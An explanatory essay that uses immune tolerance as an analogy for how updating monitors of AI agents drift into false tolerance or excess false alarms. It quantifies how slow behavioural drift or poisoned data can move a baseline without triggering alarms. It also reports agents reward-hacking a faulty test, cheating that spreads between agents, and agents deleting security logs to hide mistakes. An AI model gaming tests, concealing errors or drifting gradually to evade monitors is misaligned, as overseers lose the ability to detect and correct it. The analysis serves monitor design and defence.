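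Most regulatory T cells come from the thymus. Very strong binding to a self-peptide usually kills a developing T cell, while somewhat weaker binding can turn it into a regulatory cell, according to *Age-Related Changes in Thymic Central Tolerance*. The outcome also depends on competition between developing cells for a limited number of places as regulatory cells. Mature regulatory cells suppress other T cells by touching them directly, releasing inhibitory molecules, and absorbing the interleukin-2 those cells need.

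Other regulatory T cells form later, in the body's tissues, which helps with changes that the thymus can't prepare for. Karlsson Hedestam and Kämpe write that regulatory T cells prevent the rejection of a fetus during pregnancy and help the body tolerate its resident microbes. Suppression also has to continue throughout life. *Dormant pathogenic CD4+ T cells are prevalent in the peripheral repertoire* reports that healthy mice carry dormant T cells that could attack their own tissues, and that removing regulatory T cells can bring on autoimmune disease.

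In a monitor, the counterpart would be a separate component that checks alarms and cancels those it recognises as harmless. In the payment example, a developer could train a small classifier on legitimate payments and use it to cancel the matching alarms. The original monitor would keep its weights and threshold, so its ability to detect log deletions wouldn't change. If the classifier stopped cancelling alarms, the false alarms would return all at once, much as losing one gene removes suppression in IPEX.

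Too much suppression is also dangerous. Regulatory T cells gather in tumours and can protect them from immune attack, and clinical trials are testing antibodies that remove these cells. A component that cancels alarms could likewise hide real attacks, particularly if an attacker worked out which payments it accepts. Unlike the immune system, software can store every cancelled alarm with its original score, so reviewers can check a random sample.

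## When does an updating monitor come to accept what it should flag?

If harmful behaviour develops slowly enough, a rolling baseline absorbs each small change before the next one arrives, and the monitor reaches false tolerance without ever raising an alarm. For the simplest update rule, a short calculation shows how slow the change has to be.

### The speed limit of a rolling baseline

Suppose an agent's behaviour moves in one direction by d at every step, measured in standard deviations of its usual variation. At each step, the rolling average closes a fraction a of the gap between the newest measurement and the baseline. If g is the gap just before one update, the gap before the next is

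g′ = (1 − a)g + d

The gap grows as long as the drift adds more than the update removes. It stops growing when d = a·g, so it settles at

g = d/a

A monitor that raises an alarm at k standard deviations therefore never flags a drift slower than a·k per step. With a = 0.01 and k = 3, the limit is 0.03 standard deviations per step. The table shows a drift of 0.02, ignoring random variation from case to case.

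| Steps | Behaviour has moved | Baseline has moved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 300 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 |

If the agent started out reading 100 customer records per task, with a standard deviation of 10, it would be reading 300 by the end without raising an alarm on any task. When behaviour drifts steadily, the monitor in effect measures how fast it is changing rather than how far it has moved.

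Random variation makes this particular drift easier to notice. If the variation follows a normal distribution and the monitor flags only unusually high values, it flags about 0.1% of tasks before the drift and about 16% once the gap reaches 2, which someone would probably investigate. A drift a quarter as fast (d = 0.005) is much harder to spot, because the gap settles at 0.5 and the monitor flags about 0.6% of tasks. Behaviour then takes 4,000 tasks to move 20 standard deviations, and the monitor raises about 25 alarms over that period instead of the usual five.

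Reducing a proportionally lowers the fastest drift that can escape an alarm. At a = 0.001, any drift faster than 0.003 per step eventually raises an alarm, but the baseline takes ten times as long to adapt to a harmless change.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor keeps its original estimate of the usual variation. Some monitors update that estimate too, as Shukla's joint check does, and a drift then makes it larger. For example, if a monitor computes both the average and the standard deviation from the last 1,000 tasks, a drift of 0.02 per task spreads those tasks over 20 of the original standard deviations. This raises the measured standard deviation from 1 to √(1 + 20²/12), or about 5.9. The newest task is 10 units above the window's average, which is only 1.7 measured standard deviations. This distance peaks at about 2.7 measured standard deviations early in the drift, so an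 alarm set at 3 never goes off. Once a steady drift has filled a long window, the distance can't exceed √3, or about 1.7, measured standard deviations, however fast the drift is.

### How far hostile data can move a baseline

An attacker who can send data to the system could cause such a drift on purpose. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much hostile data this would take and what prevents it. Their detector flags any new case that lies more than a fixed distance from the average of its training cases. They assumed the attacker knows everything about the detector but can only add new cases, and that the detector learns only from cases it accepts.

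Suppose the detector keeps a window of n cases and updates by the rolling average with a = 1/n. An accepted case lies at most one radius from the centre, so it can move the centre by at most 1/n of a radius. This is the earlier speed limit a·k, with the radius in place of k. Moving the centre by D radii therefore takes at least Dn hostile cases.

If the detector keeps every case it has accepted, each new case has less influence on its centre than the one before. If it held n cases before the attack, i hostile cases can move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so moving it D radii takes at least n(e^D − 1) hostile cases.

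| Shift of the centre | Hostile cases with a window of n | Hostile cases with full memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 radii | 0.5n | 0.65n |
| 1 radius | n | 1.7n |
| 3 radii | 3n | 19n |
| 5 radii | 5n | 147n |

With n = 1,000, a shift of three radii takes 3,000 hostile cases in the first design and about 19,000 in the second. But the second design's full memory makes the detector slow to adapt to legitimate changes and gives little extra protection against small shifts.

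Changing which old case the detector drops doesn't solve the problem. Kloft and Laskov simulated a rule that replaces the stored case most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety in the window. The centre still moved in proportion to the amount of hostile data, and in data with many dimensions it moved even faster than under the rolling average.

All these figures assume that the attacker supplies all the data. Normally harmless cases keep arriving and pull the centre back. Let v be the hostile share of the data. On average, hostile cases push the centre forward by at most v/n radii per step. Harmless cases still average out at the old centre, so they pull it back by (1 − v)D/n. The two forces balance at

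D = v/(1 − v)

and the expected shift can't exceed this value, however long the attack lasts. A hostile share of 5% can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, and a share of 15% by 0.18. Three radii would take 75%.

The pull weakens if the boundary moves so far that it starts to exclude harmless cases, because the detector then stops learning from them. Kloft and Laskov therefore set a limit f on the false positive rate. When the rate exceeds f, the system restores a safe earlier version of the detector and stops updating for a while. The expected shift is then at most

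(v + f(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − f))

With v = 5% and f = 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if the detector accepts every harmless case. To measure the false positive rate reliably, they suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it. The protection works because a baseline that moves towards harmful behaviour also moves away from some harmless behaviour, so a rise in false alarms can be an early sign of false tolerance.

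A test of the bounds used 2,950 real web requests from a German research institute and 20 kinds of attack from a security-testing toolkit. The attacks lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so a small shift in the boundary would hide them. According to the bound, an attacker would have to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For an attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, a simulated attempt failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

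Such shares would be hard to reach on a busy website, but perhaps not on an AI service. If each agent has its own baseline, as AWS advises, an attacker who controls one agent's tasks may supply nearly all the data for that baseline, in which case only the weaker bound of Dn cases applies. Sharing a baseline among many agents would dilute the hostile data, but it would also make the monitor less sensitive to what is unusual for any one of them. The stronger bound also assumes that the average of harmless cases stays at the old centre, whereas developers use rolling baselines because they expect that average to move.

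### Missed cases that become training data

A monitor's own misses can produce false tolerance, even without an attacker, when reviewers check only the flagged cases and developers retrain the monitor as if all the others were harmless.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as having to evaluate a decision system with data that it helped select. *PinSieve* (2026) gives an example from a working system that checks the quality of online content. Items the system escalates usually get a label, but many that it passes never do, so its developers estimate the misses from a weighted audit.

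In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, reviewers would confirm the monitor's 43 correct alarms and relabel its 99 false ones as harmless. The 57 harmful conversations it missed would also enter the training set as harmless. They make up only 0.6% of the cases labeled harmless, but more than half of all the harmful conversations.

The damage is greatest where misses are concentrated. Suppose some agents delete security logs to hide mistakes, and the monitor catches 40% of these deletions, depending on incidental details such as file names. Reviewers label the caught deletions as harmful, and the other 60% enter the training set as harmless. If the retrained monitor can't tell the two groups apart, it fits the labels best by giving every such deletion a 40% chance of being harmful. With a threshold of 50%, it flags none of them. Reviewers then see no log deletions, so every new one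 enters the training data as harmless and the estimate falls towards zero. If the first monitor had caught 60%, the same procedure would have led the second to flag them all. Real monitors are unlikely to switch so sharply between flagging all and none, but the example shows how retraining can improve overall recall while the monitor stops flagging one kind of harm.

A developer can avoid the false labels by training only on reviewed cases, but this leaves the blind spot in place. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) analyses systems that receive the true label only for cases they predict to be positive. Such a system can collect too few examples from the regions where it misses positive cases, so it may never correct itself, even with continual feedback.

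Whether errors make an updating monitor more lenient or stricter depends on which cases someone checks. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes the opposite situation in fraud detection. A company that blocks a new account never learns whether the customer was honest, while any fraud it let through eventually comes to light. False alarms therefore enter the training data as fraud, which probably leads to more false alarms.

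People also sometimes discover harm from AI agents, but often late. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip of 18 July. If a monitor had missed the tip, and developers had retrained that monitor on recent traffic at the end of July and again at the end of August, both rounds of training would have treated the tip as a harmless example.

In a self-labelled update, the monitor's verdicts supply the harmful labels too. *ADAPT* (2025) discusses this in malware detection, where developers often retrain a detector only on its high-confidence predictions. That works as long as those predictions are mostly right. As malware changes, more of them are wrong, and retraining reinforces the errors, an effect researchers call self-poisoning. The errors can be false alarms as well as missed malware. MORPH, a detector that learns this way, has a high false positive rate.

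### When cheating becomes common

The log deletions in the example made up a constant share of the agents' work, but harmful behaviour can also spread among agents that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

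Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to particular tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In other experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check labelled each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

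Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%.

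The habit disappeared when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a separate experiment, where agents solved two problems within one conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

Vaid didn't test a monitor under these conditions, so what follows is an inference. Suppose a detector like the one Kloft and Laskov studied watches such a network but updates on every case, including those it flags. Harmless work averages out at the original centre, and the cheats lie L radii away from it. If the cheats make up a share v of the data, the centre moves by vL, which leaves the cheats (1 − v)L away. The detector accepts them if that distance is at most one radius, so L can be no more than 1/(1 − v). This limit is 1.12 radii at a cheating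 share of 11% and 1.43 at 30%. Once the baseline had caught up with each share, the same cheats at a distance of 1.3 radii would raise alarms at 11% but not at 30%.

A detector that left flagged cases out of its updates would keep flagging these cheats. But a classifier trained on the labels in the shared record would learn to pass the cheats and flag honest work, because the automatic check accepted cheats and rejected correct code.

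A monitor's misses could also make cheating more common. If agents can see which submissions the monitor has passed, a missed cheat might encourage them to cheat, as an accepted one did in these experiments. The extra cheats would then enter the monitor's next training set. It is unclear how often this would happen in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test.

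### Speed and tolerance in the immune system

Some immunologists think the immune system, too, responds to the speed of a change. Pradeu and Vivier (2016), in *The discontinuity theory of immunity*, argue that it attacks when its exposure to an antigen (a molecule that an immune receptor can bind) changes suddenly, but that it becomes tolerant when the exposure is constant or changes slowly. In their theory, a slow or lasting change becomes the immune system's new reference point, much as it would with a rolling baseline. The idea builds on Grossman and Paul's work on tuning but covers the whole immune system, including cells that respond to general signs of infection or damage.

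Much of the evidence comes from chronic infections and cancer. T cells that face the same virus for a long time gradually lose their functions, and so do T cells in tumours. Drugs that block certain inhibitory receptors can restore the attack on a tumour. Repeated injections of an allergen can also make patients less allergic to it. Chronic inflammatory diseases fit the theory less well, because the immune system keeps attacking a stimulus that seems to persist. Pradeu and Vivier suggest that the exposure may really come and go, but they had no proof.

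They also point out that the outcome depends on how quickly the immune system adapts compared with how quickly it attacks. Natural killer cells destroy body cells that lack normal MHC molecules. In mice, a population of natural killer cells took several days to adapt to surroundings without those molecules but only a few hours to kill cells that lacked them. A sudden loss of the molecules would therefore provoke an attack long before tolerance could develop. A rolling baseline takes roughly 1/a steps to adapt.

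Pradeu (2019), in *Immunology and individuality*, compares the discontinuity theory's predictions with those of the older self–nonself theory, in which the immune system attacks whatever is foreign to the body. A rolling baseline matches the discontinuity theory's predictions in all four cases, if the body's own material represents harmless behaviour and foreign material represents harmful behaviour.

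| What the system meets | Self–nonself theory | Discontinuity theory | Rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body's own material, changing fast | Tolerates | Attacks | Flags |
| The body's own material, constant or changing slowly | Tolerates | Tolerates | Accepts |
| Foreign material, constant or changing slowly | Attacks | Tolerates | Accepts |
| Foreign material, appearing suddenly | Attacks | Attacks | Flags |

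A monitor is most at risk in the third row's case, which is also where the comparison with the body is weakest. Many of the foreign things the body tolerates are harmless gut microbes. But a slow change in an AI agent can end in the same damage as a fast one. An agent that works up to copying a whole customer database over 4,000 tasks is as harmful as one that starts doing so overnight.

### Two models of slow-growing threats

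Arias, Herrero and colleagues (2015), in *The growth threshold conjecture*, propose a different mechanism, which acts after T cells have already started to respond. Their model treats the T cell population like a weight on a spring:

T″ = λP − κT

P′ = rP − βTP

Here T is the number of active T cells, P is the number of pathogens and r is the pathogens' growth rate. The other letters are positive constants. Pathogens make the T cell population grow, while the term κT brings it back towards its resting size. T cells kill pathogens at a rate that depends on how often the two meet.

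A fast-growing pathogen pushes hard enough to keep the T cells multiplying until they have eliminated it. If the pathogen grows slowly, the push is too weak to balance the pull, and the T cell population shrinks while some pathogens are still alive. The population as a whole responds differently to fast and slow growth, although no single T cell measures the growth rate. Arias and colleagues note that slow growth is a known but puzzling way for dormant tumours and some pathogens to escape immune attack.

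In their model, T cells that bind their target very strongly clear it whatever its growth rate. The researchers therefore reinterpret screening in the thymus. By removing the strongest binders, this screening would set the growth rate below which the remaining T cells tolerate a population, whether foreign or part of the body. The closest counterpart in monitoring is a probe trained on one specific harm. It scores the content of each case, so its scores don't depend on how gradually such cases became common. It loses this advantage if developers retrain it on its own misses.

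The discontinuity theory itself had no detailed mathematical form until Mauffette Denis, Mochulska and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical model and geometric insights in the discontinuity theory of immunity*, built one. In rescaled units, their simplest version is

dT/dτ = κI + T(αI − 1)

dI/dτ = 1 + I(r − T)

where I is the size of the infection or tumour, r is its growth rate, T is the number of T cells and τ is time. The infection recruits new T cells and makes existing ones multiply, and the T cells kill infected cells. The model also assumes that an infection dies out once it falls below a minimum size.

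A fast-growing infection provokes a large wave of T cells, which drives it below the minimum size and so clears it. A slow-growing one provokes a smaller wave, and the infection persists alongside a modest number of T cells. Across a wide range of starting sizes, the outcome depends only on the growth rate, but the immune system always clears a large initial dose. Similarly, a monitor with a rolling baseline flags a big enough jump, however slowly behaviour changes afterwards. The immune model's result depends heavily on the assumed minimum size, because without it the model gives chronic infections at every growth rate.

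Mauffette Denis and colleagues then simulated two infections that activate the same T cells. When each was simulated alone, the slow one became chronic and the other, which grew 2.5 times as fast, disappeared. When they were simulated together, the outcomes reversed. A slow infection that was already established protected later infections over a much wider range of growth rates. A tumour might benefit from this by growing slowly at first and speeding up later. But a large enough sudden dose of the second infection could lead the T cells to clear both. These are predictions from a simplified model that leaves out long-term immune memory and differences in how receptors bind.

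A slow drift can also make a monitor less sensitive to sudden changes if the monitor updates its estimate of the usual variation, although for a different reason. In the example with a window of 1,000 tasks, the drift raised the measured standard deviation to 5.9. The alarm level is then about 17.6 units above the window's average, and the agent is already 10 units above that average. A sudden jump in the same direction therefore has to exceed 7.6 units to raise an alarm, compared with 3 before the drift began.

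### Rival views of what triggers an attack

Immunologists disagree about whether speed is what matters. *The immune system as a regulator of normal physiology* (Forrester, Kuffova and Dick, 2026) reviews several alternatives. The self–nonself theory doesn't easily explain why the body tolerates the huge number of foreign antigens on its resident microbes. In Polly Matzinger's danger theory, signals from damaged or stressed tissue start the immune response. Arturo Casadevall's damage-response framework defines a pathogen by the damage it causes, which depends on both the host and the microbe. Jean-Laurent Casanova puts more weight on the host and attributes severe infections to defects in the patient's immunity.

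Forrester and colleagues credit the discontinuity theory with explaining why the same stimulus can produce tolerance in one situation and an attack in another. They themselves think the immune system mostly does quiet maintenance, such as clearing dead cells, and that attacks are the exception. Pradeu accepts that future experiments may lead researchers to revise or abandon the discontinuity theory.

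The danger theory suggests an alternative to a rolling baseline, which is to look directly for damage, such as deleted logs or money leaving an account without approval. A monitor that did this could catch a harmful act even if the agent had worked up to it gradually, but only after some of the damage had occurred.

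## When does an updating monitor raise more false alarms?

Updates can also make a monitor flag a growing share of harmless behaviour. Because harm is rare, even a small rise in this share adds many false alarms for each correct one. For example, suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If it checks a million agent steps, 100 of them harmful, it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. If updates raise the false positive rate to 2% and recall stays the same, reviewers receive another 9,999 false alarms without finding any more harm.

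Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where p is the harmful share of all cases, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. In this example precision is 0.9%. The same monitor would reach 48% if 1% of steps were harmful, and 99% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. It could therefore do very well in a balanced test and still bury its reviewers in false alarms. For half of its alarms to be correct in the million steps, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%.

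### How a baseline narrows

An updating monitor can raise more false alarms even when behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose an anomaly detector measures one normally distributed quantity, such as the length of a task, and flags anything more than two standard deviations from the average. Every week the developer removes the flagged cases and refits the detector on the rest, to keep harmful behaviour out of the baseline. All the tasks are in fact harmless and vary as much as they always did.

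In the first week the detector flags 4.6% of tasks. These are the most extreme ones, so the remaining tasks have a smaller standard deviation, 0.88 of the original. Two of the new standard deviations equal only 1.76 of the old ones, and the next week 7.9% of tasks fall outside. If the limit is now c original standard deviations from the average, the next limit is

c′ = k √(1 − 2cφ(c) / (2Φ(c) − 1))

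where k is the number of standard deviations at which the detector flags a case, φ is the normal density and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Updates | Limit, k = 2 | False positive rate, k = 2 | Limit, k = 3 | False positive rate, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.6% | 3.00 | 0.27% |
| 1 | 1.76 | 7.9% | 2.96 | 0.31% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 10.0% | 2.96 | 0.31% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 13.1% | 2.95 | 0.31% |
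| Many | 1.45 | 14.7% | 2.95 | 0.31% |

When the data are normally distributed, a detector with a cutoff of three standard deviations removes so few cases that the baseline barely changes. With a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values, the same cutoff starts with a false positive rate of 1.4% and ends at about 2.8%. If the cutoff is below √3 (about 1.73) standard deviations, the range of values the detector accepts keeps shrinking until it flags almost everything. For normal data and a cutoff of 1.5 standard deviations, the false positive rate rises from 13% to 27% after one update and 38% after two.

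A percentile rule doesn't keep the false positive rate stable either. If the developer sets each new threshold so that 1% of last week's unflagged cases exceed it, each updated monitor accepts only 99% of the cases the previous version accepted. After n updates the false positive rate is 1 − 0.99^(n+1), which is 2% after one update, 10.5% after ten and 41% after a year of weekly updates. The threshold reset that Shire and Kim tested avoids this because it uses a stored set of harmless prompts that still includes the high-scoring ones.

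### What to do with the flagged cases

A detector that learns from everything can develop false tolerance, but one that learns only from what it didn't flag narrows its definition of normal with each update. Human review can address both problems, but it takes a lot of work. If reviewers checked a random half of the alarms and returned the harmless cases to the training data, the two-standard-deviation detector's false-alarm rate would settle at 6.3% instead of 14.7%. With a million steps per update, reviewers would still have to check more than 30,000 alarms each time.

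Legitimate new behaviour, for example after a model update, makes it harder to choose whether the baseline should include flagged cases. When an agent goes from 10 tool calls per task to 20, as in the earlier example, a rolling baseline that includes every case eventually adapts. A baseline that excludes flagged cases may never adapt, because the new tasks raise alarms and are therefore left out. The false positive rate then rises as the agent does more tasks in the new way. Fixed probes can also flag too many unfamiliar inputs, as some probes Google tested for Gemini did with very long prompts.

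### False alarms that become labels

A self-labelled update adds the flagged cases to the training set as examples of harm, which goes further than dropping them. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a similar loop with records from 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. A model predicts which patients will die. If it wrongly predicts a death and the doctors trust the prediction, they may give painkillers instead of treatment. The patient then dies, and the next version of the model learns from hospital records that match the prediction.

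Adam and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 10% of the data, updated it in batches on another 70% and tested it on the rest. They set the first threshold for a false positive rate of 20%. When the simulated doctors always trusted the model, the false positive rate rose with each update, even though the researchers reset the threshold every time to bring the rate back to its target. The AUC stayed about the same. Some of the cases they used to set the threshold already had false labels, so errors counted as correct predictions. The rate rose faster when they left the threshold unchanged.

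The speed of the rise in false alarms also depended on the update method. Training only on the newest batch produced the fastest rise, and refitting on the past year alone was also among the worst methods. Keeping the original training data slowed the rise because those labels were still correct. This is a problem for developers, because a monitor has to be trained on recent data when behaviour really has changed. The feedback loop was also considerably slower when doctors often distrusted the model.

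A monitor that blocks an agent's commands can create a loop like the one in the earlier fraud example if the developer counts every blocked command as harmful.

But a correct alarm can also produce a false label that leads the monitor to raise fewer alarms. CHARTwatch, a model at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, warns staff about patients on ordinary wards who may deteriorate. When the warning is right and staff act in time, the patient recovers, and the data make the alarm look false. Retraining on such data lowers the model's scores for similar patients. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimated that this would lower CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2% per retraining, though the losses add up over time. So whether an updating monitor drifts toward more or fewer alarms depends partly on what people do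 after an alarm.

Overall accuracy may not reveal either problem. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports an experiment in which an image classifier with a bias towards the label "dog" labelled part of its own future training data. Over 90 rounds the training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images. The bias also grew, and did so faster when the classifier supplied 80% of the new labels than when it supplied 50%. Yet average accuracy improved in both cases, by 1.6% and 2.4%, because the larger training set helped more than the bias hurt.

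### Training sets with too few harmless examples

Retraining can increase false alarms, even when every label is correct, if too many of the examples are harmful. Developers often retrain a monitor because it missed something, so the new examples tend to be harmful. If nearly every mention of gambling in the training data is a request for illegal betting, a classifier can do well on that data by flagging every mention of gambling.

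Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* on a guardrail sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor. A guardrail is a separate model that screens requests and replies. When staff confirm a new threat, other language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For gambling, the harmless examples are also about gambling, such as a request for ways to discourage someone from betting. The system then sorts the examples into hard and easy ones. An example is hard if the current guardrail gets it wrong at least once in eight tries or is unsure about it.

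Ming and colleagues compared several ways of choosing training examples. The old guardrail missed most harmful gambling requests, so most of the hard examples were harmful.

| Training examples on gambling | Number | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (old guardrail) | 0 | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| All | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| Hard, plus easy ones that were mostly harmful | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% |
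| Hard, plus easy ones that were mostly harmless | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |

Every retrained version raised fewer false alarms about gambling than the old guardrail, so retraining on missed harm doesn't have to make a monitor stricter. But the false positive rate varied more than fivefold depending on the choice of harmless examples. The old guardrail's over-flagging was much worse for role-play, where it flagged 67% of harmless requests, and retraining cut this to 1.7%.

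These figures cover only the topics that Ming and colleagues had just trained on. To test broader traffic, they tracked F1 scores on six public benchmarks over six rounds of retraining and found them roughly stable. F1 combines missed harm and false alarms, so it can stay stable while one rises and the other falls. In two of the six rounds, they also used an optional reinforcement learning stage that penalises missed harm more heavily than false alarms. Repeating this stage often could push the guardrail towards flagging more.

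### Reviews that follow earlier discoveries

The choice of cases to review can also distort the training data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed a simple example. A police officer visits one of two districts each day, and the chance of visiting a district equals its share of the recorded incidents. Any crime the officer discovers is added to the record. The officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to district A and an 11% chance on a visit to district B.

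If the officer starts by dividing visits equally, 52.4% of new discoveries come from B, so the officer goes to B more often and discovers still more there. In general, the odds that a new discovery comes from B are 1.1 times the odds that the officer visits B. If the officer planned each month's visits from the previous month's discoveries alone, B would get about 91% of the visits after two years. Ensign and colleagues proved that when the record keeps every incident, B eventually gets all the visits, even though the true crime rates are almost equal. Crimes that residents report themselves weaken this runaway feedback but don't remove it.

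Their correction gives less weight to discoveries in places the officer visits often. If 90% of visits go to one district, the police discard 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those in the other. In simulations based on drug-crime data from Oakland, California, the corrected system moved towards the true ratio of crime rates.

In agent monitoring, the kinds of task correspond to the districts and human reviews to the visits. If reviewers concentrate on payments because they found harm there before, most newly confirmed harm will involve payments. A classifier trained on those cases may start to treat payments themselves as suspicious, and harm in other tasks will go unnoticed.

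The police model is only partly comparable to a monitor. In the police model, a visit that finds nothing isn't recorded, whereas reviewers can record that a payment was harmless. A developer who keeps both kinds of verdict can calculate the harmful share of reviewed payments, and this share doesn't grow just because reviewers check more of them. Runaway feedback is therefore mainly a risk when the developer saves only confirmed harm. A monitor also uses the content of each case, while the police model uses only counts. Adam and colleagues raise the same objection to applying the police model to hospital patients. Every incident in the police model is a real crime, so the model describes misdirected attention more directly than false alarms.

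### What happened when developers retrained safety classifiers

Few researchers have followed the false positive rate of a real safety classifier through repeated updates. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) provide some of the best evidence in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. They added small probes to Llama-Guard-3, an open classifier that judges a user's prompt and a chatbot's reply together. The probes read the classifier's activations and reverse its verdict when that verdict is probably wrong. The researchers then simulated 100 episodes of drift by adding cases from a category of harm absent from the probes' training data.

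After each drift alarm, Sandoval and Topcu updated the probes with newly labelled cases. They accepted an update only if, on 300 further labelled cases, neither recall nor the false positive rate was more than five percentage points worse than before the drift. An update passed in 79 episodes. Compared with the probes they replaced, the accepted updates raised the false positive rate in 25 episodes (by at most 0.9 points), lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in 42.

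This is a mild tilt towards false alarms, but a rise of 0.9 points means about 9,000 more false alarms per million harmless cases. The acceptance test cannot reliably measure a rise this small, because it has about 250 harmless cases and one extra false alarm changes the rate by 0.4 points.

In another experiment, Sandoval and Topcu put several drifts in a row and used each accepted update's results as the standard for the next, so small losses could accumulate. Four updates that each added four percentage points to the false positive rate would all pass, for a total rise of 16 points. The longest run had four accepted updates, but nothing suggests that its false positive rate rose this much.

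Retraining the classifier itself had a larger effect. Sandoval and Topcu did this for one episode that the probes had failed to repair, using 480 labelled cases and five training runs. On average, recall rose from 76% to 83%, and the false positive rate rose from 4.7% to 7.5%. Four of the five runs exceeded the limit on false positives. A lower threshold would also have raised both rates, so the retrained classifier wasn't necessarily worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. After they refitted the probes to the retrained classifier, the false positive rate fell to about 3%, with a recall of 79%.

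*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The researchers collected 3,900 of them and 19,650 harmless prompts from ten months of 2023. They trained a detector on one month of human labels, then retrained it every week on its own labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, as many as a detector retrained on human labels. Without retraining, the detector caught 95.8%.

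Self-labelled updates worked here because jailbreaks changed slowly and the first detector was already very accurate. When Piet and colleagues started with only one week of human labels, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for a detector given new human labels every week. Retraining the self-trained detector monthly instead of weekly lowered its detection rate to 95.6%.

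All these comparisons measure how much the detector catches at a fixed false positive rate. They don't show whether an unchanged threshold would have raised more false alarms over time, which is the problem Adam and colleagues found even though AUC stayed steady. Still, when the detector started with a full month of data, its labels were almost identical to the human ones, so there was probably little drift of that kind. But jailbreaks made up 17% of the data. In traffic where they are far rarer, false alarms could easily outnumber real jailbreaks in each week's self-labelled training set.

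### From false alarms to missed harm

People who receive too many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. If the reviewers in the opening example had time to check only 2,000 of the 10,089 alarms and picked them at random, they would find about 18 of the 100 harmful steps, even though the monitor's recall would still be 90%.

Some evidence from hospitals suggests that an alert's effect depends on whether staff believe it. Colacci and colleagues asked clinicians about 100 consecutive CHARTwatch alerts. The clinicians disagreed with 34, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next for the patient. The survey doesn't show that earlier false alarms caused the disagreement. Distrust can help, since it slowed the feedback loop in the simulation by Adam and colleagues, but staff who routinely dismiss alerts will dismiss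 some correct ones.

Dismissed alerts can also affect the next update. A reviewer worn out by false alarms may close 200 alerts at once as harmless, including one for a real data theft. If the developer trains the monitor on those verdicts, it learns not to flag similar thefts.

Developers can reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold, but the monitor then misses more harmful steps. Suppose a monitor's scores average 0 for harmless steps and 3.6 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A threshold of 2.33 gives the original 1% false positive rate and 90% recall. An update then raises the scores of harmless payments, which make up 10% of harmless steps, by 1.5.

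| | Threshold | False alarms per million steps | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2.33 | about 10,000 | 90% |
| After the update | 2.33 | about 29,000 | 90% |
| After raising the threshold | 2.89 | about 10,000 | 76% |

The workload is back to normal, but the monitor now misses 24 of the 100 harmful steps instead of 10. Anyone who tracks only the number of alarms would not notice this. More than 80% of the remaining false alarms would still concern payments, while the missed harmful steps could be of any kind.

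### Autoimmune attacks

An autoimmune attack can widen over time, which immunologists call epitope spreading. It may begin by targeting a few epitopes, the parts of a molecule that immune receptors bind. As the attack damages tissue, dying cells release other proteins, and T cells that recognise those proteins can join the attack.

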